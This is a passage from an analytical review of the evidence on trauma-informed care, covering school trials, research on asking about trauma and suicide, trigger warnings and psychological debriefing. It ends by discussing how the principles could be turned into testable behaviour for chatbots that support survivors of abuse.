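Poor attendance is a less convincing explanation for the other programme's results. Herrera, Eno-Amooquaye and colleagues (2026), in *Trauma Informed Schools UK (TISUK) Efficacy Trial Report*, randomised 78 schools with 12,725 pupils in Year 8 (ages 12 to 13). In the 40 schools that received the programme, all staff had two three-hour training sessions, senior leaders had two days of training, and about six people per school took an 11-day diploma to learn to support vulnerable pupils directly. Consultants also helped leaders change school policy. Of the 34 trained schools that returned data at the end, 27 scored at least 76% on a measure of how fully they took part.

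The effect on externalising behaviour was −0.02, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.06, where negative numbers mean fewer problems. The Youth Endowment Fund's summary of the trial describes this as "a small positive impact". The Fund classes effects between −0.02 and 0.02 as no effect and larger ones, up to 0.10, as small. To three decimal places the figure is −0.019, which is just inside the range for no effect. Under either label, the trial is not good evidence that behaviour improved, because the interval includes zero.

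Internalising difficulties fell slightly in the trained schools (−0.08, p = 0.04). This was the only one of seven pupil survey outcomes to reach significance, and the evaluators did not correct for multiple tests. If the outcomes were independent, a programme with no effect would have about a 30% chance of producing at least one significant result. In the More Good Days trial, the estimate for internalising difficulties was slightly in the opposite direction (0.042). School connectedness, roughly a pupil's sense of belonging at school, was a little lower in the schools with the Trauma Informed Schools UK programme (−0.04), but the interval ran from −0.14 to 0.06, so the evidence for this small negative effect is no stronger than the evidence for the small improvement in internalising difficulties.

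Some staff told interviewers that suspensions and exclusions had fallen. School records instead suggest more suspensions among pupils at trained schools (0.29), but the interval is very wide (−0.37 to 0.95) and only 11 control schools supplied records. Neither the interviews nor the records are enough to show whether the training reduced suspensions or exclusions.

Herrera and colleagues also matched pupils in the trained schools who reported receiving individual or small-group support with control pupils who had similar earlier behaviour and backgrounds. The supported pupils' later behaviour scores were about one point worse. Support from school staff can occasionally do harm, but schools also tend to offer it to children whose lives are getting worse, and matching on one earlier questionnaire would not detect that. The evaluators calculated that a fairly modest hidden difference between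 the groups could explain the result. They also could not confirm that the support came from staff with the diploma.

### The missing pupils

Between randomisation and analysis, the More Good Days trial lost 49.9% of its pupils and the Trauma Informed Schools UK trial lost 69% (attrition). Gaps in background information reduced the main analysis of the Trauma Informed Schools UK trial further, to 3,685 pupils. Some schools dropped out or never returned the final survey. In the Trauma Informed Schools UK trial, the evaluators also relied on names and birth dates that pupils typed in themselves, and often could not match a pupil's two questionnaires.

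Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, but attrition can undo this. If the most disruptive pupils at trained schools miss the final survey, those schools will look calmer than they are and the programme will seem to work. The bias can also go the other way. If a programme keeps troubled pupils in school who would otherwise have been excluded, they are present to report their bad behaviour, while similar pupils at control schools have gone, so the programme looks ineffective even though it helped.

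In the More Good Days trial, pupils with more behaviour problems, suspensions or absences were more likely to be missing, and the trained schools lost more pupils than the control schools (56.7% against 44.1%). The evaluators adjusted for this statistically in several ways and the estimate stayed between 0.010 and 0.018, but such adjustments can only correct for recorded differences.

In the Trauma Informed Schools UK trial, the control schools lost more pupils (74.8% against 63.8%), probably because they had no trainers keeping in touch with them. The trial's report includes a "worst case" check, which is supposed to give missing pupils at trained schools the maximum score of 20 and missing control pupils a score of 0. Doing this for every missing pupil would have produced a gap of about 14 points against the programme. The reported estimate instead moved slightly in the programme's favour,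 because the check added only 53 pupils to the analysis, so it offers almost no reassurance. Both trials found an effect near zero even though attrition was heavier among trained schools in one and control schools in the other, which is a little more reassuring.

### Why changes in staff might not reach pupils

The Trauma Informed Schools UK report describes a large improvement in staff attitudes, with an effect of 1.24 and an interval from 0.05 to 2.42. Staff answered questions such as whether pupils are doing their best with the skills they have, and their answers were scored from 1 to 7. At the end, trained staff averaged 5.34 and control staff 5.23. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.62 at the start, so an effect of 1.24 should mean a gap of more than three-quarters of a point, but the actual gap was about a tenth of a point. Herrera and colleagues warn that the small number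 of control staff who replied (125, compared with 544 trained staff) may have inflated the figure. An effect of around 0.2 seems more plausible.

That would be fairly close to the result of the More Good Days trial, where most effects on the same questionnaire were between 0.11 and 0.14. The Youth Endowment Fund's summary calls these "moderate", which is correct under its own thresholds, but none was statistically significant. In both trials, many staff did not answer the final survey, and those who did may have been keener than the rest. Staff attitudes most likely improved modestly, which fits the research on training health workers, but neither trial found a clear gain for pupils.

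One explanation is that pupils needed more time. In the Trauma Informed Schools UK trial, schools used the training with pupils for only the last six or seven months, and the evaluators recommend following pupils for two to three years. This is reasonable, although the More Good Days results show no sign of a benefit growing over time. The estimate was −0.023 partway through and 0.010 at the end, a negligible change for the worse.

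Many schools also already had similar training. In the More Good Days trial, 74% of the schools assigned to the programme reported that staff had recently received training on how trauma and other past experiences affect pupils. Some control schools in the Trauma Informed Schools UK trial reported trauma-informed training. The trials therefore measured the effect of adding another programme, which is likely to be smaller than the effect of some training compared with none.

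A third possibility is that only pupils who have lived through trauma benefit, as the theory would predict. Neither trial's main analysis separated these pupils from the rest. Stepanous and colleagues cite research in which more than one in three young people had experienced a potentially traumatic event by age 18. If a third of pupils improved by 0.14 standard deviations and the rest did not change, the average improvement would be about 0.047, just within the More Good Days interval. That trial is therefore consistent with a small benefit to survivors, but hard to reconcile with a large one unless survivors were much rarer or the missing pupils were very different.

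The Youth Endowment Fund concluded that it could not recommend for or against the Trauma Informed Schools UK programme because attrition was too high. It has no further plans to evaluate or invest in the programme, but still considers it sensible for schools to be aware of trauma.

### A verdict of "strong evidence"

Switchboard, an American resource for organisations that work with refugees, published *Do trauma-informed school practices lead to improved mental health and academic outcomes* (2025) four months before the trials came out. It cited "strong evidence" that such practices hold significant promise, based on 15 systematic reviews, 11 of which reported positive outcomes.

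The verdict depends on how Switchboard grades evidence. It classes every systematic review as strong evidence, regardless of the quality of its studies, but a randomised trial as only moderate. The 2019 Campbell review therefore counts as strong evidence even though it includes no studies. Switchboard does list it among the four inconclusive reviews, and acknowledges that most of the 11 positive reviews rest on moderate or weaker studies.

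The details support a much weaker conclusion than the headline. One of the reviews covered 33 studies of what teachers do, and 32 of them found some benefit, but most were pilots or preliminary work. Another covered four whole-school models, which all had good results, but only in small studies with weak methods. Two large trials then found roughly no effect. This pattern is what one would expect if the early results came mainly from poor designs and selective publication. Switchboard itself rates the evidence for whole-school programmes as weaker than the evidence for therapy.

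### Therapy delivered in schools

Much of the positive evidence in Switchboard's summary comes from trauma-specific treatment delivered in schools. A counsellor or psychologist works with individual pupils or small groups who have symptoms or are at high risk, usually with methods from cognitive behavioural therapy. The Campbell reviewers excluded these programmes from their search because they are trauma-specific treatment, but said their call for caution should not stop schools from offering evidence-informed programmes for trauma symptoms.

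Trauma therapy has a considerably better record. According to Switchboard, a 2019 review by Herrenkohl and colleagues found clear improvements in PTSD symptoms and resilience among pupils who received individual or small-group help. Stratford and colleagues reviewed 91 studies in 2020 and found strong evidence for programmes based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The Youth Endowment Fund reports some evidence that trauma therapy can reduce children's involvement in crime and violence.

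Therapy also has a much easier task than whole-school training. The clinician works directly with a child whose symptoms can improve, and researchers then measure those symptoms. Whole-school training has to change what teachers believe, then what they do in a noisy classroom, then how hundreds of pupils behave, most of whom may have had nothing wrong with them. Even so, the evidence for therapy is uneven. In 2017, Zakszeski and colleagues reviewed 39 studies of trauma-focused work, mostly done by outside clinicians after a crisis. They found that 87% of the studies reported fewer trauma symptoms, but still called for more experiments with enough pupils.

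## Can a conversation retraumatize someone?

SAMHSA tells services to resist retraumatization, but people use the word to mean at least four things. Suppose a woman tells a housing officer that her former partner assaulted her.

- Passing distress: she cries during the interview and feels better by the evening.
- A triggered memory: a question about her door locks brings the assault back so vividly that for a few moments it seems to be happening again.
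- Lasting worsening of symptoms: her nightmares, which had almost stopped, return and continue for months.
- Harm from the listener's reaction: the officer doubts her, asks why she stayed, or makes her describe the assault to keep her place on the waiting list.

Blame and coercion are the officer's actions, while distress, memories and nightmares are effects on the woman that those actions may or may not cause. A rule about actions is easier to test, because a judge who reads the transcript can see that the officer asked why she stayed, but can't see the nightmares three weeks later. To find out whether a type of conversation makes symptoms worse, researchers need a comparison group and have to follow people for weeks or months.

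### Asking people about trauma

University ethics committees sometimes hesitate to approve trauma research because they fear that the questions will harm participants. *Does it hurt to ask?* (Jaffe, DiLillo and colleagues, 2015) pooled data on participants' reactions from 70 samples comprising 73,959 adults. Participants felt some immediate distress, but it was not extreme. People with PTSD or a history of trauma felt more, particularly in interviews, but they too generally found taking part a positive experience and did not regret it.

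An average like this can hide a badly affected minority. *Developing Guidelines for Conducting Stigma Research With Transgender and Nonbinary Individuals* cites another meta-analysis, in which about 25% of adults reported some distressing effect of taking part in trauma research. The interquartile range across studies was 4.3% to 50%. The figure also combines unexpected upset with unwanted thoughts, so it doesn't distinguish passing distress from triggered memories.

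The type of question seems to affect how distressing a conversation is. *The Burden of Research on Trauma for Respondents* describes a study by Resick and colleagues of 100 women who had PTSD after interpersonal violence and were seeking therapy. The women were assessed for three to four hours a day over three days. Only 8% found the questionnaires distressing and 19% the clinical interview, but 53% found talking about the trauma distressing. Even so, 95% were willing to do something similar again, and the women who found the assessment more of a burden were more likely to complete treatment. In this group at least, distress was a poor sign of harm. Griffin, Resick and colleagues likewise found in *Participation in Trauma Research* that the vast majority of 430 survivors of domestic violence, rape or physical assault tolerated trauma assessments very well.

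Results for young people are similar. *Talking about trauma* (2025), a systematic review of 17 studies with 40,660 participants, found that those aged up to 18 reported more benefits than costs. Participants with symptoms or a history of trauma were more vulnerable to the costs. In *Maltreatment history, trauma symptoms and research reactivity among adolescents*, about 380 adolescents in child protection services were asked whether the questionnaire had upset them more than they expected. Their average rating was 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 6. Those with severe symptoms gave higher ratings.

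All these participants were volunteers, which limits what the studies can show. Among students in Northern Ireland who answered questions about sexual trauma, those who had experienced it were no more likely to find the questions too personal. But as *Rethinking Sexual Trauma Research* points out, the recruitment advertisements had told the students what to expect. Anyone who expected to find the questions unbearable presumably didn't sign up. In *Study* (2015), a University of Nebraska-Lincoln news release about the meta-analysis, DiLillo adds that participants in well-run research are safe and can stop at any time.

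Much of this research also measures how people felt about taking part, not whether their symptoms were worse a month later. It is good evidence that questions about trauma seldom cause severe distress among people who have agreed to answer them, but much weaker evidence on whether the questions cause a lasting increase in symptoms.

### Asking about suicide

Research on asking people about suicide comes closer to testing for lasting harm, because several studies include a comparison group that wasn't asked. Polihronis and colleagues (2022), in *What's the harm in asking?*, pooled eight such studies and found no statistically significant effect of asking on suicidal thoughts and behaviour, self-harm or distress. They still wanted more trials with a low risk of bias before drawing a firm conclusion. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018), a meta-analysis of 13 articles, also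 found no significant harm.

Some researchers go further and suggest that asking about suicide helps. Blades and colleagues pooled 20 samples with 13,192 people in 2018, and *Asking about suicide does not cause harm, in fact it may help*, a post on the mental health research blog The Mental Elf, explains their results. In seven samples with a comparison group, exposure to questions or other material about suicide had no effect on suicidal thoughts. Suicidal thoughts fell only in the four samples measured before and after exposure, and some of those people would probably have improved anyway. The finding that adolescents benefited twice as much as adults relies on a single sample of 89 adolescents. The result for suicide attempts is more encouraging, because in four samples with a comparison group (5,261 people in total), those exposed to the material were less likely to report an attempt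 afterwards.

*Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* summarises a randomised trial in schools by Gould and colleagues that also offers some support. Pupils who answered questions about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts than other pupils. Among pupils already at high risk, those who answered the questions were less distressed than those who did not.

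A chatbot might ask the same person about suicidal thoughts many times, and that person might be a child. Hennefield and colleagues (2026) screened 192 children, with an average age of ten, for a year. They asked the 124 children with a history of suicidal thoughts every week and the other 68 every month. According to The Mental Elf's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts*, children who completed more surveys did not have significantly more positive results, and answering one survey did not make suicidal thoughts more likely at the next. In the lower-risk group, the odds of a positive result rose slightly over the year (odds ratio 1.04, interval 1.00 to 1.09), but only 1.6% of that group's surveys were positive, so chance could easily account for the rise. The study is weaker evidence than the trials because every child answered the questions, which left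 no unasked group for comparison.

On the whole, little evidence supports the belief that asking about suicide plants the idea. But ethics committees had approved all the studies in the Blades analysis, and The Mental Elf notes that the studies probably had safeguards for participants. They don't show what happens when someone answers yes and gets no useful response.

### Warnings and triggered memories

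If a subject might upset someone, warning them first seems an obvious courtesy. Researchers have tested this by giving some participants a trigger warning and others none, and then showing everyone a disturbing text or film. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2024), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, combined 12 studies of this general kind. The Association for Psychological Science's *Caution* sets out the findings:

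- People who had read a warning were more anxious beforehand (five studies).
- They were just as distressed as the others after seeing the material (nine studies).
- They viewed it at about the same rate when they had a choice (five studies).
- They understood written material equally well (three studies).

*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, as summarized on the Australian suicide prevention site Life in Mind, found that warnings increased people's anxiety before they saw the material (d = 0.43). The average person who received a warning was more anxious than about 67% of those who did not. Warnings had almost no effect on distress afterwards (d = 0.02). In a survey reported in *Students’ Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 60% of students correctly predicted that warnings would increase their dread. However, 48% expected to avoid the material, and the experiments do not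 support that expectation.

Bridgland and colleagues report in Heterodox Academy's *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings* that 142 of their 144 effects came from samples that included trauma survivors. Many of those samples also included other people, so this only partly answers the objection that warnings are meant for survivors, not for the average student. They suspect that warnings fail because a warning tells people they may be upset but not what to do about it. When one study asked participants what came to mind on seeing a warning, most mentioned no useful way of coping.

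These experiments are a reason not to rely on warnings that a topic may be distressing, but they don't test whether it helps to offer a real choice about discussing it. Participants had already agreed to take part, and few may have felt free to refuse, but someone who hears "may I ask what happened?" can say no and talk about something else.

*Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* describes a study by Kimble and colleagues in which 123 undergraduates, some with trauma histories, read a passage about physical and sexual assault. Distress was highest straight afterwards and lower at two and 14 days. Students who probably had PTSD were more distressed at all three points, most likely because of the disorder and not the reading. The distress caused by the passage seems to have been temporary, but a general distress rating would not show whether the passage had brought back a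 particular memory, as in a flashback.

Recalling a traumatic memory, as patients do deliberately in prolonged exposure, does not necessarily cause lasting harm. Purnell and colleagues (2024) note that clinicians often fear retraumatizing patients through therapy, but that research doesn't currently support this fear. In the few studies available, patients whose symptoms temporarily worsened during treatment did not seem to do worse in the end. These findings come from treatment, where the patient has consented and a therapist is present. They are less reassuring about a chatbot that sets off a flashback while helping someone with a tenancy form, since a flashback is frightening even if it causes no lasting harm.

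### When talking made people worse

Most of the evidence that talking about trauma can do lasting harm comes from trials of psychological debriefing. The psychologist Jeffrey Mitchell developed the best-known version in the 1980s for groups of emergency workers. Hospitals and other services later adapted it for individual victims of accidents, burns and crime, usually as a single session soon after the event.

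Mayou, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims* (2000, reprinted 2003), followed up 106 people admitted to an Oxford hospital after road accidents. Some had been randomly selected to be offered an hour of debriefing, mostly within two days of the accident. The debriefer took each patient through the accident in detail, encouraged them to express their feelings, and told them it was better to talk about the experience than to suppress it. Three years later, the researchers could assess 61 of the patients. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in intrusive memories and avoidance. But among the quarter or so who had started with the worst symptoms, the debriefed patients still had them, while the others had largely recovered. This gap had already appeared at four months.

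This is the result people usually cite, and it depends on about 17 patients. The debriefed patients among them also had worse injuries, and once the researchers adjusted for this, the difference was only borderline significant. The debriefed group as a whole was worse off in other ways too. For example, 20% described major chronic health problems, against 3% of the comparison group. Injuries seem a much likelier cause of most of that difference than an hour's conversation. But debriefed patients still reported more pain after adjustment for injuries.

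Cochrane's *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, a systematic review of 15 randomised trials, found no evidence that a single debriefing session prevents PTSD or reduces distress. In one trial, people who received debriefing had about two and a half times the odds of PTSD a year later (confidence interval 1.24 to 5.09). The reviewers concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop.

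Supporters of debriefing consider this verdict unfair, and *Revisiting the debriefing debate* (2023) sets out their case. The Oxford trial and a trial with burns patients both had longer follow-up and reported harm, but in both, the debriefed patients had more severe injuries than the control patients. Adjusting for this removed the harmful effect on trauma symptoms in the burns trial. The debriefers also often lacked proper training, kept some sessions too short and went into more detail than Mitchell's method requires.

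The same paper pooled studies of debriefing after traumatic events at work, which is closer to debriefing's original purpose. Across 17 controlled comparisons, symptoms were slightly milder with debriefing (−0.11 standard deviations), but the interval ran from −0.28 to 0.07, which includes no effect. Studies without a comparison group showed a much larger improvement of 1.78 standard deviations, probably in large part because many people recover anyway. Improvement on that scale could easily have convinced practitioners that debriefing worked. A newer review, *The Effectiveness of Debriefing on the Mental Health of Rescue Teams* (Ancarani, Garijo Añaños and colleagues, 2025), found only six eligible studies, with 4,751 participants. Some reported fewer symptoms, while others reported no effect or possible harm.

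More sessions may not solve the problem. *Multiple session early psychological interventions for the prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder* (Roberts, Kitchiner and colleagues, 2019) found some benefits but concluded that the evidence was too uncertain to recommend such programmes for everyone exposed to a traumatic event.

Several differences might explain why recounting a trauma helps in therapy but not in debriefing. Debriefing takes place within days of the trauma, includes people who would have recovered without it, and usually ends after one session. Prolonged exposure therapy is for people who already have PTSD, and it lasts for weeks. Mayou and colleagues suggest that very early exposure may interfere with normal recovery, or that their instructions led patients to brood on the accident. The trials can't separate these explanations. They also didn't test the amount of detail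 on its own, although *Revisiting the debriefing debate* quotes "do not probe too hard" as one of four lessons from earlier writers.

The claim that pressing for detail causes lasting harm is plausible but not well established. The stronger practical argument against pressing for detail is that the trials found no reliable benefit to justify the risk.

Experiments on writing suggest that describing trauma in detail is not always harmful. The International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies cites one of them, *Further examination of the exposure model underlying the efficacy of written emotional disclosure* (2005), in its *Trauma Disclosure Fact Sheet* (2026). In that study, people with a trauma history and at least moderate symptoms wrote about the same traumatic event each time, different traumatic events, or everyday matters. Those who wrote about the same event improved more than the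 others. Unlike the accident victims in Oxford, they wrote without anyone questioning them. Typing to a chatbot can resemble this kind of writing, at least until the chatbot starts asking for more detail.

### How the listener reacts

In Elliott and Fallot's example, ward staff told patients not to bring up old trauma. The staff asked no questions about trauma, so any harm came from their response. Psychologists have studied such responses mainly by asking survivors how people reacted to their disclosures and comparing the answers with measures of mental health.

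In 2019, Dworkin, Brill and Ullman combined 51 studies of survivors of sexual assault and other interpersonal violence. According to the news release from UW Medicine, the University of Washington's health system, bad reactions may do long-lasting damage even when they come from well-meaning loved ones. Its examples include "At least it wasn't worse!" and "Let's take your mind off of this." The second is particularly relevant to chatbots because a designer could easily mistake a change of subject for a safe response.

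A 2025 paper by Thoresen and colleagues found that how others reacted to disclosure was associated with survivors' mental health in the first six months after a sexual assault, independently of how much support survivors felt they had in general. *Chipped or Whole?*, which draws on nine focus groups with 45 survivors of sexual violence, found that disclosure could lead towards healing or further trauma, depending on the response.

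These studies can't establish how much of the damage the reactions cause, because nobody can randomly assign survivors to a listener who blames them. The association is fairly consistent, but some of it probably arises because symptoms affect the reactions survivors get or report. People with severe symptoms may notice or remember criticism more, and may have told more people, which gives them more chances of a bad reaction.

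The evidence that kind reactions help is less clear. *Disclosure of Intimate Partner Violence to Informal Social Support Network Members*, a literature review, reports that victims rated positive reactions, such as being believed, as the most common and most helpful. But among people harmed by someone close to them, positive reactions do not appear to be associated with milder PTSD, while negative reactions are associated with more severe PTSD. If this is right, a chatbot might help users more by never blaming them than by expressing more sympathy.

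### From human listeners to chatbots

Almost all of this evidence concerns human listeners, questionnaires, or texts and films. With a chatbot, as with a questionnaire, nobody is watching the user's face, and questionnaires caused less distress than interviews. But a chatbot can also press for detail, as an interviewer can. Unlike either, it is available at any hour and can go over the same memory night after night, which would be a concern if brooding contributed to the problems with debriefing.

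The most detailed discussion of generative AI and traumatic memory concerns images. Degenhard, Rietzler and colleagues (2025), in *Describe Me Something You Do Not Remember*, consider using image generators in exposure therapy for complex PTSD, a condition that can follow repeated trauma, often in childhood. The patient describes a memory, the system produces a picture, and the patient asks for changes until it fits. This could make exposure therapy available to people whose memories are too individual for ready-made scenes. The paper lists six risks:

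- overwhelming emotion as the memory returns
- unintended flashbacks
- avoidance, which can lead patients to drop out
- retraumatization, if the patient becomes overwhelmed again
- rejection of the technology
- false memories.

These are mostly known risks of exposure therapy or of complex PTSD. The paper argues that AI could make several of them worse, but it does not measure how often they occur. A small change to the patient's description can produce an entirely different picture, which can trigger an unexpected flashback. A picture can also fill in details that the patient never remembered. A chatbot that suggests what happened next creates a similar risk in text, and Degenhard and colleagues advise against systems suggesting how a patient's story might continue. They want a therapist to be present with full control over the level of exposure, but someone using a general-purpose chatbot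 at home has no therapist present.

In their early findings, specific aspects of a traumatic memory often seemed to bring it back, but the researchers could not accurately predict which ones. A chatbot with a list of forbidden topics would therefore block many harmless conversations and still miss triggers like the door locks that brought back the woman's memory at the housing office.

A rule against retraumatization would work better if it started with the listener's conduct. It could forbid a chatbot from doubting or blaming someone who discloses abuse, and from requiring an account of the abuse before helping. The evidence that such reactions cause lasting symptoms is only correlational, but avoiding them has little downside. The rule could also forbid the chatbot from asking for details of the event uninvited, while letting users describe as much as they like. The evidence for this restriction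 is weaker and comes mostly from debriefing in the first days after a trauma. The restriction also needs exceptions for details that affect the user's immediate safety.

Evidence from volunteers gives little reason to forbid conversations about trauma or to treat every sign of distress as a violation. That evidence doesn't show whether a particular chatbot leaves people worse off, and judges can't tell from transcripts either. A developer could test this by randomly varying how the chatbot responds to disclosures and measuring consenting users' symptoms several months later.

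## How can each principle be turned into chatbot behaviour?

A chatbot avoids one of the main weaknesses of trauma-informed programmes in schools and hospitals, where staff often missed training and some planned changes may never have happened. Once an operator adds a sentence to a chatbot's instructions, the model receives it in every later conversation. The model may still not follow it, but the operator can run a thousand test conversations overnight and count how often it does, which a head teacher cannot do with school staff.

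Other parts of trauma-informed care have no real equivalent in a chatbot. A clinic can give a patient the same clinician at every visit, but a chatbot's manner can change overnight when its developer replaces the model. A chatbot also has no experience of trauma. The company that runs it could apply the framework to its own staff and policies, but a user would see little of this in the chatbot's replies.

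A chatbot could also follow all six principles perfectly and leave its users no healthier. The Trauma Informed Schools UK trial found no clear gain in pupils' behaviour despite fairly full participation. Doubt about whether the approach helps matters less for chatbot behaviour that has almost no downside, such as explaining why a question is necessary, than for behaviour that makes a chatbot slower, vaguer or less useful.

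### Adapting the principles to software

*Trauma-Informed Design* describes how researchers in human-computer interaction adapted SAMHSA's principles in 2022 into a framework called trauma-informed computing. They wanted it to address both abuse through technology, such as stalking with spyware, and accidental harm, such as a routine security alert that brings on a trauma reaction. They warned designers not to ask people about trauma without suitable training. They described the framework as a continuing commitment rather than a one-time checklist, which leaves unclear how anyone would test for it.

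*Trauma-Informed Design* itself describes a smaller and more concrete project. With a $5,000 grant, a designer reworked the website of an American state coalition against domestic violence, matching each change to one of SAMHSA's principles and to an established usability rule. The designer simplified some of the text from postgraduate level to a reading age of about 11 to 14. Visitors can now tap a phone number to call it, because some have only a couple of minutes alone with a phone in the bathroom. These changes would help almost anyone, so the objection that trauma-informed care is just competent service under another name applies to websites too.

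Kollig and colleagues looked for the six principles in 38 papers on 28 mental health chatbots. They recorded whether each paper used a principle's name, and separately whether it described a related idea in other words.

| Principle | Papers that name it | Papers with a related idea |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 8 | 32 |
| Trustworthiness and transparency | 18 | 29 |
| Peer support | 1 | 3 |
| Collaboration and mutuality | 11 | 26 |
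| Empowerment, voice and choice | 3 | 35 |
| Cultural, historical and gender issues | 2 | 25 |

The counts of related ideas include loose matches. In 16 of the 25 papers, the idea counted as related to culture was accessibility, which researchers mostly measured with general ease-of-use questionnaires on which a well-made banking app could score well. Only one paper defined the principle it named, trust.

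Most of the measures concerned how users felt. One study assessed safety by asking whether people felt calm or anxious, and several used the Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire from therapy research about shared goals and personal bond. A developer can learn from these scores whether users were comfortable, but not which of the chatbot's sentences to change. Only one of the 28 chatbots relied entirely on generative AI, and half had some form of crisis response, though researchers had rarely tested it.

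Three systems for survivors of abuse offer more specific examples. Chayn, a nonprofit that supports survivors of gender-based violence, ran a chatbot called Little Window from 2017 to 2020 to help people find information about domestic abuse, divorce and asylum. In 2025 it released Survivor AI, which drafts letters asking online platforms to take down intimate images posted without consent. AinoAid, developed in a European Union project, answers questions about domestic violence in Austria, Finland, Germany, Spain and the French island of La Réunion. It finds relevant passages in a library written by specialists, and a language model turns them into a reply.

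Survivors have also told researchers what they would want from a chatbot. Vogt, Giljohann and colleagues (2025), in *From needs assessment to usability testing*, interviewed 80 women in the countries where AinoAid operates. Hui, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives and preferences of domestic violence survivors*, interviewed 36 people in Hong Kong, eight of them men. Both teams recruited mainly through support organisations, so they heard mostly from people who had already found help. Few of the women in Europe had used a chatbot, and the Hong Kong interviewers gave people five minutes to look at examples such as GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. The interviews are therefore a better guide to what survivors fear and need than to how they would judge a chatbot today.

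### Safety

Someone who asks a chatbot about an abusive partner may be sharing a phone with that partner. Hussain and Spencer's *Chatbots and the Complexities of Delivering AI-enabled Support to Survivors*, an account of Chayn's experience, recommends that a chatbot save nothing on the user's device and let users replace what they have typed. AinoAid needs no registration, and an always-visible button swaps the page for Google. The button doesn't clear the browser's history, so AinoAid also advises users to browse in private mode and delete their history. Such advice has to be short. The state coalition's website used to open with a safety warning so long that visitors had to scroll through it. The designer cut it to three points: someone may be monitoring you, this button leaves the site, and you should delete your history afterwards.

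A tester can check most of this without judging the chatbot's wording. She starts a conversation about abuse, presses the exit button on every screen, and looks for anything left behind, such as a page that reappears with the back button, a notification, or a copy of the chat on the family tablet. General-purpose assistants usually keep a list of past conversations, which is dangerous for a few users even though it is convenient for most.

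A chatbot's advice can also be dangerous. Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, drew 2,797 questions from victims' posts on a Reddit forum about stalking, and collected 250 replies from three general-purpose models and two chatbots for survivors. Of the replies they checked by hand for accuracy, 19.6% contained damaging guidance. Changing a password or resetting a phone is normally sensible after a security breach, but it can alert an abuser, destroy evidence or provoke an attack. All five systems gave some advice that ignored the risk of escalation. HopeChat, one of the two chatbots for survivors, did worse than the general-purpose models on several measures.

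When a chatbot suggests changing a password, blocking someone or resetting a device, a specification could require it to warn the user that the other person may notice, and to advise the user to consider saving evidence first. Specialists can then ask the chatbot a fixed set of questions and record whether the warning appears. This requirement is more useful than "be safe" because a developer who fails it knows what to fix.

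Unlike a receptionist, a chatbot cannot see who it is dealing with, and the person using the phone may be the abuser. Tabassum and colleagues set aside 242 questions that seemed to come from people with abusive intentions, about one for every twelve from victims. AinoAid's designers try to leave out instructions that a violent partner could use, but an explanation of how tracking works can inform abusers as well as victims.

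Vogt and colleagues asked 669 members of a German online panel to rate AinoAid. The safety question was yes or no, scored 1 or 2, so the average of 1.07 means that about 93% of people said they felt safe. The paper reports safety as the best-rated feature, ahead of empathy at 2.19 (lower is better), but empathy was rated on a five-point scale, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. The 93% is encouraging, though only 17% of the panel had experienced domestic violence themselves, and feeling safe during a rewarded survey is weak evidence of what a partner might find on a user's phone.

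### Trustworthiness and transparency

Little Window had a cat as its mascot and an opening message indicating that no humans staffed it. But when Chayn reviewed the chat logs, it found distressed people who thought they were talking to a person and were using the chatbot as a crisis service. Hussain and Spencer do not say how many users made this mistake, but they suspect that people ignored the opening message because they were desperate for someone to talk to. Little Window's answers covered only a few topics, so it often failed to understand these users. Chayn took it offline in April 2020.

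An opening notice is therefore too weak a requirement. A better one is that the chatbot correct users when their messages show that they think it is a person. If a user asks whether it will be on shift tomorrow, or begs it to come and fetch her, the next reply should say that it is a computer program and can't do that. A tester can write fifty such messages and count how many the chatbot corrects. She can also ask people after a conversation what they thought they had been talking to, which would identify those who mistook the chatbot for a person without showing it. Current models understand far more than Little Window did, so users will see fewer failed answers that might have revealed they were talking to a program.

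Hussain and Spencer generally advise against building chatbots for domestic violence support, although they accept that chatbots can guide people through structured content. Survivor AI follows this advice by having users fill in a form instead of holding a conversation. Developers of general-purpose assistants don't have this option, because survivors already use their products. *Intentional By Design* (Holden, 2026) reports a survey of 645 people, including 259 survivors of sexual assault, in which at least one in four used chatbots to help process their experiences.

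Users also need to know who can read what they write. Chayn promises on its *Survivor AI* page, "We don't store or access any information you share." Blum Dumontet (2026), in a presentation on the tool, adds that the data stays on the user's side. A tester can partly check such a promise by recording what leaves the browser. But if text goes to a language model on another company's servers, she can't tell whether that company keeps a copy without seeing its contract or an independent audit. This matters particularly to survivors because, as Holden warns, chatbot conversations can become evidence in court.

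A chatbot should answer correctly when a user asks who will see the conversation, because a privacy policy alone is not enough. Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues (2026), in *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots*, tested the mental health chatbot Woebot against their design requirements and found that it did well on transparency overall but often buried crucial information deep in its resources. A language model has no built-in information about its operator's storage rules and may generate a reassuring but unfounded answer, so the operator has to put the facts into its instructions. If certain messages can lead a company to contact a relative or the police, users should learn this before they disclose anything, just as Elliott and Fallot want clients to hear in advance when staff would use restraint.

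This honesty can conflict with warmth. Members of the AinoAid panel wanted more empathy, a more personal style, more follow-up questions and emojis. Rossi, Huyskes and Jorgensen (2026), in *Resisting Humanization*, defend Chayn's decision not to make its chatbot seem human. They argue that survivors face impersonation and coercive control more often than most people, and that a chatbot which seems human may encourage dependence and a false sense of safety. They also cite research in which training models to be warmer made them less reliable. Chayn tries to convey warmth through calming colours instead. Kollig and colleagues collected conflicting design advice, with some researchers recommending humour and human-like speech and others a robotic name and no invented past.

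The conflict shrinks if the chatbot's warm statements are about the user rather than itself. "He had no right to do that to you" is kind, and equally true whether a person or a chatbot writes it. "I know how you feel" and "I'll always be here" are false when a chatbot writes them. A judge could check for claims of feelings, memories or constant presence and ignore the rest of the tone. Some lonely users would still prefer the false sentences and be disappointed by a chatbot that follows this rule.

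### Empowerment, voice and choice

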